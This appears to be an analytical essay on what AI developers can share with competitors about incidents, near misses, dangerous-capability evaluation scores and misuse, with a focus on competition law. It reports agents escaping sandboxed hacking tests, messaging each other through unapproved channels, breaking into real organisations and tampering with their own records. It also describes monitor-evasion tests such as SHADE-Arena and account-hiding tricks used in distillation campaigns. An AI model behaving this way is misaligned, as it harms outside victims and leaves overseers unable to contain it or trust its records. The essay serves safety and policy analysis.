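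The Forum's agreement is meant to prevent this by limiting how a recipient may use the information. It permits nine uses, such as improving evaluations and detecting threats, all of which must serve safety or security. This rule would forbid B's sales team from using the score, but it is harder to enforce when the researcher who reads the score also advises on B's launch.

Outsiders who are not competitors often have early knowledge of this kind. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days before the launch, so it must have known about the model at least two weeks ahead. METR does not sell a competing model, so it cannot use the knowledge to set a price. Competition would be at risk if METR passed the results to one of Anthropic's rivals.

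### Whether later publication makes an exchange safe

Telling a competitor something before publishing it can be unsafe, even if the developer already plans to make it public. In the example above, every word that A sent to B in April appeared in the June system card.

The argument failed in a European case about bananas. Several importers announced reference prices for northern Europe each week, and some of them phoned each other beforehand, often only a day earlier, to discuss market conditions and likely price trends. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the finding that these calls restricted competition by object, even though the market learned the reference prices soon afterwards. A day's notice was enough because the importers set their prices every week. An AI developer could change a subscription price just as quickly, but would need longer to bring forward the release of a new model.

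Developers also change their minds about what to publish. If A cancels its model in May, B will hold a score that nobody else will ever see. Even a published document can change. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after launch because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly, and it removed a chart from another section. METR wrote the first draft of its summary on Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before the two published it. A researcher who shares a draft in good faith may therefore reveal more than the final version does.

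Limiting exchanges to material that will later be public would also exclude some of the most useful content. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share tools and resources that are "too sensitive to release publicly" because they could help people do harm. A collection of working jailbreaks is an obvious candidate for this kind of sharing, since publishing it would help attackers as well as defenders.

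The argument works better when the information reveals little about future products. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025, warned affected organisations and the authorities, and published its report about two months later. If it had also warned OpenAI in September, OpenAI would have learned how a group of spies worked but almost nothing about Anthropic's next model, so the two-month gap would hardly have mattered.

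It also works better once a developer has announced its plans. On 28 September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) announced that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, would follow "in the coming weeks". If Anthropic had sent a competitor one of Haiku's safety scores the next day, the message would have revealed little about the launch date. A score for resistance to hidden instructions would probably have been harmless, but a hacking score could still have shown how good the model was at programming, and so how much Anthropic might be able to charge for it.

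## Incident and near-miss reports

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted scope. Developers have good reason to share these reports, because a competitor may be about to make the same mistake. But a full explanation of an incident usually describes the model, the test and the schedule around it.

### Two cases from July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them as agents in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents communicated through unapproved channels, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16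 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had done it. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had used an internet connection that should not have been there, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out.

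### What each part of a report reveals

| Field | What a rival learns about safety | What it learns about the business | Does it need this to prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | What behaviour to look for | How capable the model is, if the feat was difficult | Yes, in outline |
| Cause | Which weakness to look for | Sometimes, how the developer trains its models | Yes |
| Model | Whether models on sale pose the same danger | What the developer has not yet released | Rarely |
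| Stage of training | When to start taking precautions | How close a launch may be | Only "training", "testing" or "on sale" |
| Scale | How far the problem can spread | Computing power, amount of testing or number of customers | A rough idea at most |
| Suppliers | Whether it uses the same faulty product | Which companies the developer depends on | Only if it uses the same supplier |
| Customers and victims | What kind of organisation is at risk | Whom its sales staff might approach | No, the type is enough |
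| Fix | What to change | What the fix costs and which work it delays | Yes, without the cost |
| Date of the fix | Whether the danger is over | When testing can resume | Only whether a fix exists |

How much an account of an incident can reveal to rivals depends on the techniques the models used. Anthropic's models used basic ones, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a rival learns little about how good they are. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws and combined them, which is much harder. A rival can conclude that the underlying model would also be good at finding bugs for paying customers. Other developers still need to know roughly what the agents did, because an environment that can contain a model that guesses passwords may not contain one that discovers new flaws.

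A report's explanation of the cause can also include commercial details. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to misbehave when given an impossible task. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test it was using, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Other developers can learn from this that agents need a safe way to give up. They don't need the figures, which show rivals that OpenAI's models had together solved the other 700 tasks, or 78 percent.

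Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for a very long time, with reasoning budgets far beyond those in its products. The warning that larger budgets bring more risk is useful even if OpenAI doesn't disclose how large the budgets were.

### Unreleased models and the number of agents

One model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, did most of the hacking. OpenAI disclosed that it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A rival can guess from this what OpenAI wants its future products to do well.

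The technical report also mentions a second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, whose agents gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI published this only eight days before Astra's launch, when it was already calling Astra its next model. If OpenAI had told a rival on 20 July, the rival would have known more than six weeks before the launch that models from this family were in testing. Anthropic revealed a similar fact when it described one of its three models as both an internal research model and its latest, which showed rivals that it had something newer than Mythos 5.

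The number of agents is useful to other developers because it shows how widely a problem can spread. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 used an unapproved message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. A rival that also knew how much text the average agent produced could multiply that by the number of agents launched to estimate how much computing power OpenAI uses for a test.

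OpenAI withheld some figures on the length of the agents' records, saying they were intellectual property. It also withheld part of one agent's name, which METR replaced with "[big]". The missing part was apparently a large number, perhaps the agent's budget for its task.

The scale of an incident in a product already on sale can reveal how many customers the developer has. If developer A tells developer B that a fault affected 4,000 business accounts, or 2 percent of the total, B can work out that A has 200,000 business accounts.

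### Suppliers, victims and fixes

A supplier's name matters mainly to developers that use the same supplier. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. OpenAI told JFrog about one of these flaws on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. JFrog can warn all its customers and send them a fix, so OpenAI doesn't have to tell its rivals which tools it uses.

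Anthropic named Irregular, the contractor whose test environment had the open connection. A contractor that works for several developers can warn them all about a mistake like this, but it should not tell them whose model exposed it or when the test took place.

The developer needs to tell the victims directly, but rivals don't need to know who they are. Anthropic named none of the three victims, and OpenAI used "Organization 1" for another company whose service the agents had misused. If a victim is also a customer of the developer, a rival's sales staff could use the published name to pursue its business.

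A developer can usually share a fix safely if it leaves out the resulting delays and expense. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests. It says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also disclosed that its response had delayed its most advanced research at significant cost, but other developers don't need that information to copy these measures.

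Incident reports rarely need to give the exact date of a fix, because "fixed" or "not yet fixed" is enough for other developers to know whether the danger is over. OpenAI's timeline shows that it had shut down its work with one family of internal models by 23 July and stopped all training of the model mainly responsible two days later. A rival that learned this privately at the time would have known that OpenAI had just lost the use of an important research model.

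### Anthropic's report rewritten for rivals

Anthropic's report is a good one to rewrite because the cause was simple. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
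- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- In the remaining run, the internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and contacted the victims on 27 July, and published its account three days later. It could have sent rivals a version like this on the day it found them:

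During hacking tests in a contractor's environment, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the developer and the contractor had left a connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for their target, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. They used only basic techniques, and some carried on after seeing evidence that the systems were real. Developers can reduce the risk of similar incidents by checking every route to the internet before a test begins, monitoring the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems it may attack. They can also search the records of earlier tests, including those in contractors' environments, for the same mistake.

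This version leaves out the models, the contractor, the dates, the victims and the number of runs. Rivals might still guess it came from Anthropic, since so few frontier developers exist, but they would learn very little about its products or plans.

The main loss is the comparison between the three models. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real. This may mean that newer models behave better, which other developers would want to know. But Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and the finding also makes its latest model look good.

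### Near misses

A near miss is an event that ends before it causes harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were escaping from their test environments.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach. By 26 May agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

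An early warning might have helped Anthropic, which did not find its incidents until July, although the first had occurred in April. The main obstacle to a warning was probably that OpenAI had not recognised the near miss, rather than competition law. The OpenAI leaders who handled a security problem in early July still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Near misses are harder to share safely than incidents. They are rarely public, and they often involve unreleased models because developers look for dangerous behaviour before launch. A full report from OpenAI in late May would have revealed that it had started training new research models. It would have been safer for OpenAI to report that agents in separate environments can leave each other messages in shared storage, and that other developers should check for this.

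The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting, which suggests that a developer could write two versions of an incident report, a full one for an authority and a short one for its rivals. The authority may need to know the model, the dates and the victims, but rivals don't need most of these details.

The Forum warns that if laws define incidents too broadly, companies may volunteer fewer early warnings. It also thinks taking part in an exchange should not by itself create a duty to report. Its members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping the rules narrow. Even so, an engineer may well hesitate to mention a minor problem if doing so starts a formal process. A Senate bill from July 2026 would create a voluntary reporting system, according to Lau and colleagues.

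### What a count of near misses reveals

Even a count of near misses can show how much a company is testing. If a near miss occurs in a fraction *p* of tests and a company reports *k* of them, it has probably run about *k*/*p* tests.

Suppose A once mentioned that one run in 1,000 ends in a near miss. It then reports 50 near misses in April, 55 in May and 160 in June. B can estimate that A carried out 50,000 runs in April, 55,000 in May and 160,000 in June. Such a large increase suggests that A is preparing a launch.

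B could be wrong, because A might have improved its monitoring or be testing a model that misbehaves more often. But either fact would also interest a competitor.

Small counts reveal less because chance affects them more. If near misses occur independently, a count of *k* typically varies by about √*k*. A count of 160 varies by about 13, or 8 percent, whereas a count of 4 could easily have been 2 or 6. Anthropic's six harmful runs amount to one in 23,501, but four of them came from the same scenario, so this rate would be a poor guide to its future testing. The total of 141,006 runs is more revealing because it gives rivals a minimum for the number of hacking tests Anthropic has run, although the company did not say what period it covered.

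Reporting only the rate of near misses would hide how much a developer was testing but show rivals how reliable its model was. Describing a new kind of near miss without figures is safer. If others need to know whether the problem is widespread, a neutral body could say that more than one developer has seen it.

### Whether a report without context is still useful

Safety researchers may object that they cannot learn much from an accident without knowing its context. The Frontier Model Forum warns against burdening members with information that lacks context or clear relevance. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. It also contains no code, unlike the report Hugging Face had published in July. Anyone trying to reproduce the failure would want the prompt and the code.

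METR's investigation also shows the value of detail. METR began with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. After OpenAI provided a much fuller set, METR found that some agents had tampered with their own records. However, METR is not a competitor, and it studied the unredacted records on OpenAI's premises.

METR could also publish its main findings without many of the details. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased others. It says that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its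 conclusions.

Anthropic's response is better evidence that a short report can be useful. The news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a supposedly sealed environment was enough to make Anthropic check its own environments. It began its review two days after OpenAI's first announcement, five weeks before the technical report came out. Within another day it had found its three incidents, even though their cause was different from OpenAI's.

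But a short warning may not be enough to fix the problem. OpenAI believes its agents began communicating without permission because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks. Other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models, but to prevent it they might need to know which tasks and rewards encouraged it. Those details could also help them build a competing product. OpenAI had METR leave out some information about how it had trained and used the model. An outside investigator such as METR could study these details and tell other developers which training practices to avoid.

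## Dangerous-capability evaluation results

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how strong a model is by testing whether it can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, companies increasingly run these tests throughout a model's development as well as just before launch. Many of the results therefore describe unreleased products.

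### How an evaluation runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers and publishes its methods in some detail. Its simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are much harder. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, in which the model must complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

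Testers give the model tools, a goal and a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its ranges. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run several and report the success rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

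The developer then compares the results with a danger threshold and decides what safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. This decision usually depends on more than one number. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, combines automated tests with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers.

### From the test method to a series of scores

The test itself is the least sensitive thing developer A can send developer B. A can share the tasks, the scoring rules and advice on running them without mentioning any of its models, and B can then test its own models. Felstead thinks that designing and trying out such tests together would probably count as joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, so a court would weigh its effects on competition before ruling it illegal.

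A developer's choice of tests can reveal how capable its models are, even if it doesn't share the results. Developers write harder tests when their models start passing the old ones, so if developer A suddenly asks for help with a much harder hacking test, developer B can guess that A's model has started passing the easier ones.

Results on a released model are a little more sensitive, but B could usually have bought access and run the test itself. Rivals sell each other's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal* reports that Google's cloud business is adding OpenAI's models to its catalogue. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to Grok Build, SpaceX's coding platform. That agreement restricts how the models and their outputs may be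 used, so buying access does not give a rival unrestricted use of them.

A pass or fail result on an unreleased model is much more useful to B, which can use it to set prices, as it did after the safety call in the earlier example.

The most sensitive thing is a series of exact scores from successive versions of the same model.

### How a series of scores dates a decision

Suppose A tests an unreleased model every four weeks and shares the results with B for safety reasons. The model scores 20 percent on 2 March, 35 percent on 30 March and 50 percent on 27 April. B also knows that A will decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards, once it scores 65 percent.

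The score has risen by 15 points every four weeks, or 3.75 points a week. B assumes this trend will continue and expects a score of 65 percent on 25 May. So on 27 April, B can predict the date of A's decision four weeks in advance, although A has never mentioned a date. In general, if the latest score is *s*, the threshold is *T* and the score rises by *r* points a week, the score will reach the threshold in (*T* − *s*)/*r* weeks.

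B would often know the threshold, because developers publish some of theirs. For example, Anthropic has published a threshold of 85 percent on its test of engineering problems for a model able to replace its research staff. A rival that privately received the scores of Anthropic's next few versions on that test could do the same calculation.

Sometimes B needs only one private score, because it can take the rate of improvement from public research. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 among the best models. If A tells B that its model can manage four-hour tasks, and A's threshold is eight hours, B can guess that A will get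 there in about five months, assuming A keeps pace with the industry.

### Why the forecast may be wrong

The most common weakness is a small number of attempts. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one finished it in 6 of 10, so the success rate apparently doubled.

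Chance alone could explain this difference. The standard error of the difference between two success rates, with *n* attempts each, is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*). Here that is √(0.021 + 0.024), or about 21 points, which is large relative to the 30-point difference. A 95 percent confidence interval suited to small samples runs from −12 to +60 points, so the results are compatible with the newer version being slightly worse or much better. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were split between them at random, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37 percent of the time.

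With 40 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 48 points. A rival could then be fairly confident that the model had improved, but still wouldn't know by how much.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had been unable to do. The research organisation Epoch AI also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking, from a much stronger April version. A rival can combine results from several tests in the same way, so results that are weak individually may reveal a good deal together.

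The number of attempts also determines how accurately B can forecast A's fourth score. The table gives the errors as 95 percent ranges, assuming that A's model improves in a straight line and that each attempt is independent of the others.

| Attempts behind each of A's scores | Error in B's forecast of the score | Error in B's forecast of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±32 points | About ±9 weeks |
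| 100 | ±14 points | About ±4 weeks |
| 1,000 | ±5 points | About ±1 week |

With 20 attempts, B learns little more than that the model is improving, but with 1,000 it can estimate the timing almost to the week. Safety researchers have good scientific reasons to want large samples, which also make a series of results more revealing.

Scores can also rise because the testers changed their set-up. AISI normally limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. If A had raised its token limit between March and April, some of the apparent progress would have come from the extra tokens. B couldn't correct for this unless A described its set-up. Leaving out the set-up therefore protects A, but it also makes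 the score unreliable for honest researchers, who can't correct for such changes either.

Progress is also uneven. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for cyber tasks was eight months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI called the jumps some of the largest it had seen since it began testing. It could not say whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. If AISI cannot confidently extend a curve it has spent years measuring, B should not extrapolate far from three data points. A's model might reach 80 percent in May or stall at 55 percent.

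The series still isn't safe to share, because B can gain an advantage from a better estimate of how likely a launch is, even if it gets the date wrong. In the earlier price-cut example, raising B's estimate of the chance of a rival launch from one in four to one in two was enough to make it cut its price, and an unreliable forecast can easily change an estimate that much.

### Dangerous skills that customers buy

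Scores on dangerous-capability tests matter more commercially because most of the skills tested have legitimate uses. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a criminal break in or help the software's owner fix the flaws first. OpenAI sells specialised cybersecurity models under the name Daybreak, which Tom's Guide lists among the company's products on Amazon's cloud service.

AISI's figures support the link between hacking and ordinary programming. AISI used METR's software engineering tests to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two estimates use different tasks and slightly different models, and similar rates do not prove a common cause. Still, a series of hacking scores is probably a fair guide to how quickly A's models are getting better at coding.

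Similarly, in biology, the knowledge that helps someone troubleshoot a failed experiment with a pathogen also helps a drug company, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for scientific research. The ability to work for hours without supervision is the main attraction of an AI agent, but it also worries safety researchers because people may not notice when the model goes wrong.

Tests of how a model tends to behave usually reveal less competitively sensitive information than tests of what it can do. For example, a low blackmail rate shows that a model is well behaved but not how capable it is.

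Some tests measure both general competence and a dangerous capability, and a developer can separate the two. In SHADE-Arena, a test that Anthropic uses, a model has to do an ordinary task and a harmful one at the same time, while hiding the harmful one from a second model that monitors it. Success at the ordinary task shows general competence. The ratio of harmful to ordinary successes shows whether the model is unusually good at evading oversight for its level of skill. If developer A shared only the ratio, developer B would learn something about A's safety problem and much less about its product, but not how dangerous the model was in absolute terms.

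### The 2025 joint evaluation

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already publicly available, and each company accessed the other's through an API, as business customers do. Both companies relaxed some of their models' filters to allow the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing to avoid serious misunderstandings.

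Anthropic's half of the exercise mainly tested how the models behaved in simulated situations. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used an AI auditor built on Claude to produce thousands of conversations, many of them long and strange. The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when the auditor's instructions encouraged them. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

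OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more facts. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall.

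Neither company claimed its comparisons were exact. Anthropic had built its text-only tools for Claude, and in about 6 percent of conversations, GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them. OpenAI had discovered many of its trick prompts by attacking its own models, which may have different weaknesses from Claude's.

Both companies still benefited from the exercise. OpenAI said some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios helped check its models outside the areas it normally tests, and Anthropic said it had found ways to improve its own evaluations. Some of the findings were commercially awkward, such as Claude's frequent refusals to answer. But they concerned products already on sale, and customers could read them at the same time as rivals.

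Because the tests were limited to released models, Anthropic's findings did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which launched in early August, after the tests and before the reports. If Anthropic had tested GPT-5 in June, it might have found problems that OpenAI could have fixed before launch. But it would also have learned the strengths and weaknesses of its rival's most important product several weeks before release.

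Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these take a lot of organising and each company knows little about handling the other's models. They think publishing test materials would help more developers. Anthropic has published several of its own, including SHADE-Arena.

### Access to unreleased models

Felstead thinks the 2025 exercise may have fallen short by covering only public models. He also warns that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. In 2026 he suggested that fear of regulators might explain why the two companies kept to released models, though commercial caution would explain it equally well.

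Access to a model reveals more than an evaluation score does, because the tester chooses the questions. If a company's staff can use a competitor's unreleased model for a week to test its knowledge of pathogens, they can also see how fast it answers and how well it writes code. A rule against such side tests would be hard to enforce, because anyone using the model will notice whether its answers are fast or clumsy.

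Later plans between the two companies have not gone further. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a second arrangement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the deal would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models.

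Accounts conflict about what happened next. Rai described the negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article on an investment site, that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. No second joint evaluation seems to have become public since.

In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would open its internal systems to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the firms may see checkpoints, source code and training data, and Apollo will have access to some unreleased models. Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli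 Claude*. The METR employees will not receive user data, legal material or details of how Anthropic designs its models.

METR will therefore have inside access to two competitors, and could learn how quickly each is improving. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies worry about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. Proposed precautions include having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and banning evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Since METR has agreements with both companies, such a ban could at most apply to individual employees.

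### Less revealing ways to report a score

Developers that want to warn each other about unreleased models can report results less precisely, withhold all results below a threshold, or delay sharing them. The example below applies each option to A's scores of 20, 35 and 50 percent, assuming that B expects steady progress and knows the threshold is 65 percent.

| Format | What B receives | What B can work out | What safety loses |
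|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20, 35 and 50 percent | A reaches the threshold in about four weeks | Nothing |
| Four bands of 25 points | First, second and third band | A has reached it already or will within five weeks | Changes inside a band |
| Two bands, divided at 50 percent | Low, low, high | A is improving, but there is no latest date | The difference between 50 and 95 percent |
| Threshold notice | Nothing until 25 May | Until then, A is below the threshold | Any warning before the threshold |
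| Results six months late | The first score in September | Little, if the model is on sale by then | Six months in which to prepare |

The four bands don't protect A, because B can still work out how fast the model is improving. B knows that the first score was below 25 percent and the third at least 50, so the model gained an average of more than 12.5 points between tests. At that rate, it needs at most five more weeks to climb from 50 to 65. Bands protect A only if they are wide or if A reports them once instead of every month.

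Reporting results in wide bands often deprives safety researchers of less information than they might expect. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent, so A would lose little by reporting "between 10 and 60 percent". If A has made hundreds of attempts, its estimate is more precise, and a band that wide would leave out useful information.

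Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett included threshold notices in a 2023 proposal, which Felstead describes. A developer would tell the others whenever its model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation. In one version, an outside auditor would test every developer's models and report any failures to the other developers.

A notice hides how fast A is progressing, but if A has promised to send one when it crosses the threshold, B can infer from each month without a notice that A has not yet crossed it. Small samples can also produce false notices. If A makes ten attempts, it needs seven successes to pass 65 percent, and a model with a true success rate of 50 percent will manage this in about one in six tests. The other developers might then prepare for a more capable model than A has. A notice also means little unless all developers use the same test and threshold, which they currently do not.

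Delaying publication protects A best, but it also harms safety most. Bowman and colleagues say slow publication already limits what developers learn from each other and creates blind spots. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a six-month-old result describes tasks less than half as long as those the best models can complete now.

The wait also uses up time that defenders need. AISI points out that when the most capable models are closed, defenders with access to them have some time before similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

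A can avoid part of this loss by sending exact scores to a government tester straight away and to its rivals later. AISI, which tested Mythos Preview before its deployment, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on how to protect themselves. Those businesses could begin to strengthen their networks without B learning A's score. B would still lack the warning, which matters if its next model is about to develop the same ability, so A could send B the test.

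## Misuse reports and customer account data

Unlike evaluation results, which describe a developer's product, misuse reports describe its users, some of whom are paying customers. A developer that warns a rival about an abuser may also reveal who its customers are, how much they use its models and what they pay.

Developers' misuse files cover spies, fraudsters and people interested in dangerous pathogens. The hardest case for competition law is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when another company secretly distils their models on a large scale to build a competing one.

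### The extraction campaigns of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek reach its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers. Google reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities.

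Anthropic has published detailed figures. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven. The table counts exchanges, each a request to Claude and its answer. The daily averages are simple divisions that assume the longer campaigns ran for all three months.

| Developer | February report | September report | Daily average in the September report |
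|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |

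The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

These attributions are Anthropic's own. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation against companies in China, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns* reports.

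The NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, based largely on the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But the size of a campaign doesn't show how much it improved the resulting model, and as of April, the American developers had not published evidence on that point.

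### How a developer recognises an abuser

A single request rarely reveals abuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might write. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages only about 860 per account, which may not look remarkable for an account that runs coding agents.

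Investigators look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. To find out who was behind a campaign, Anthropic compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same people on their own services.

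Abusers try to break these links. Alibaba used one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that relied on disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned the group, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct ban may not show which company was responsible.

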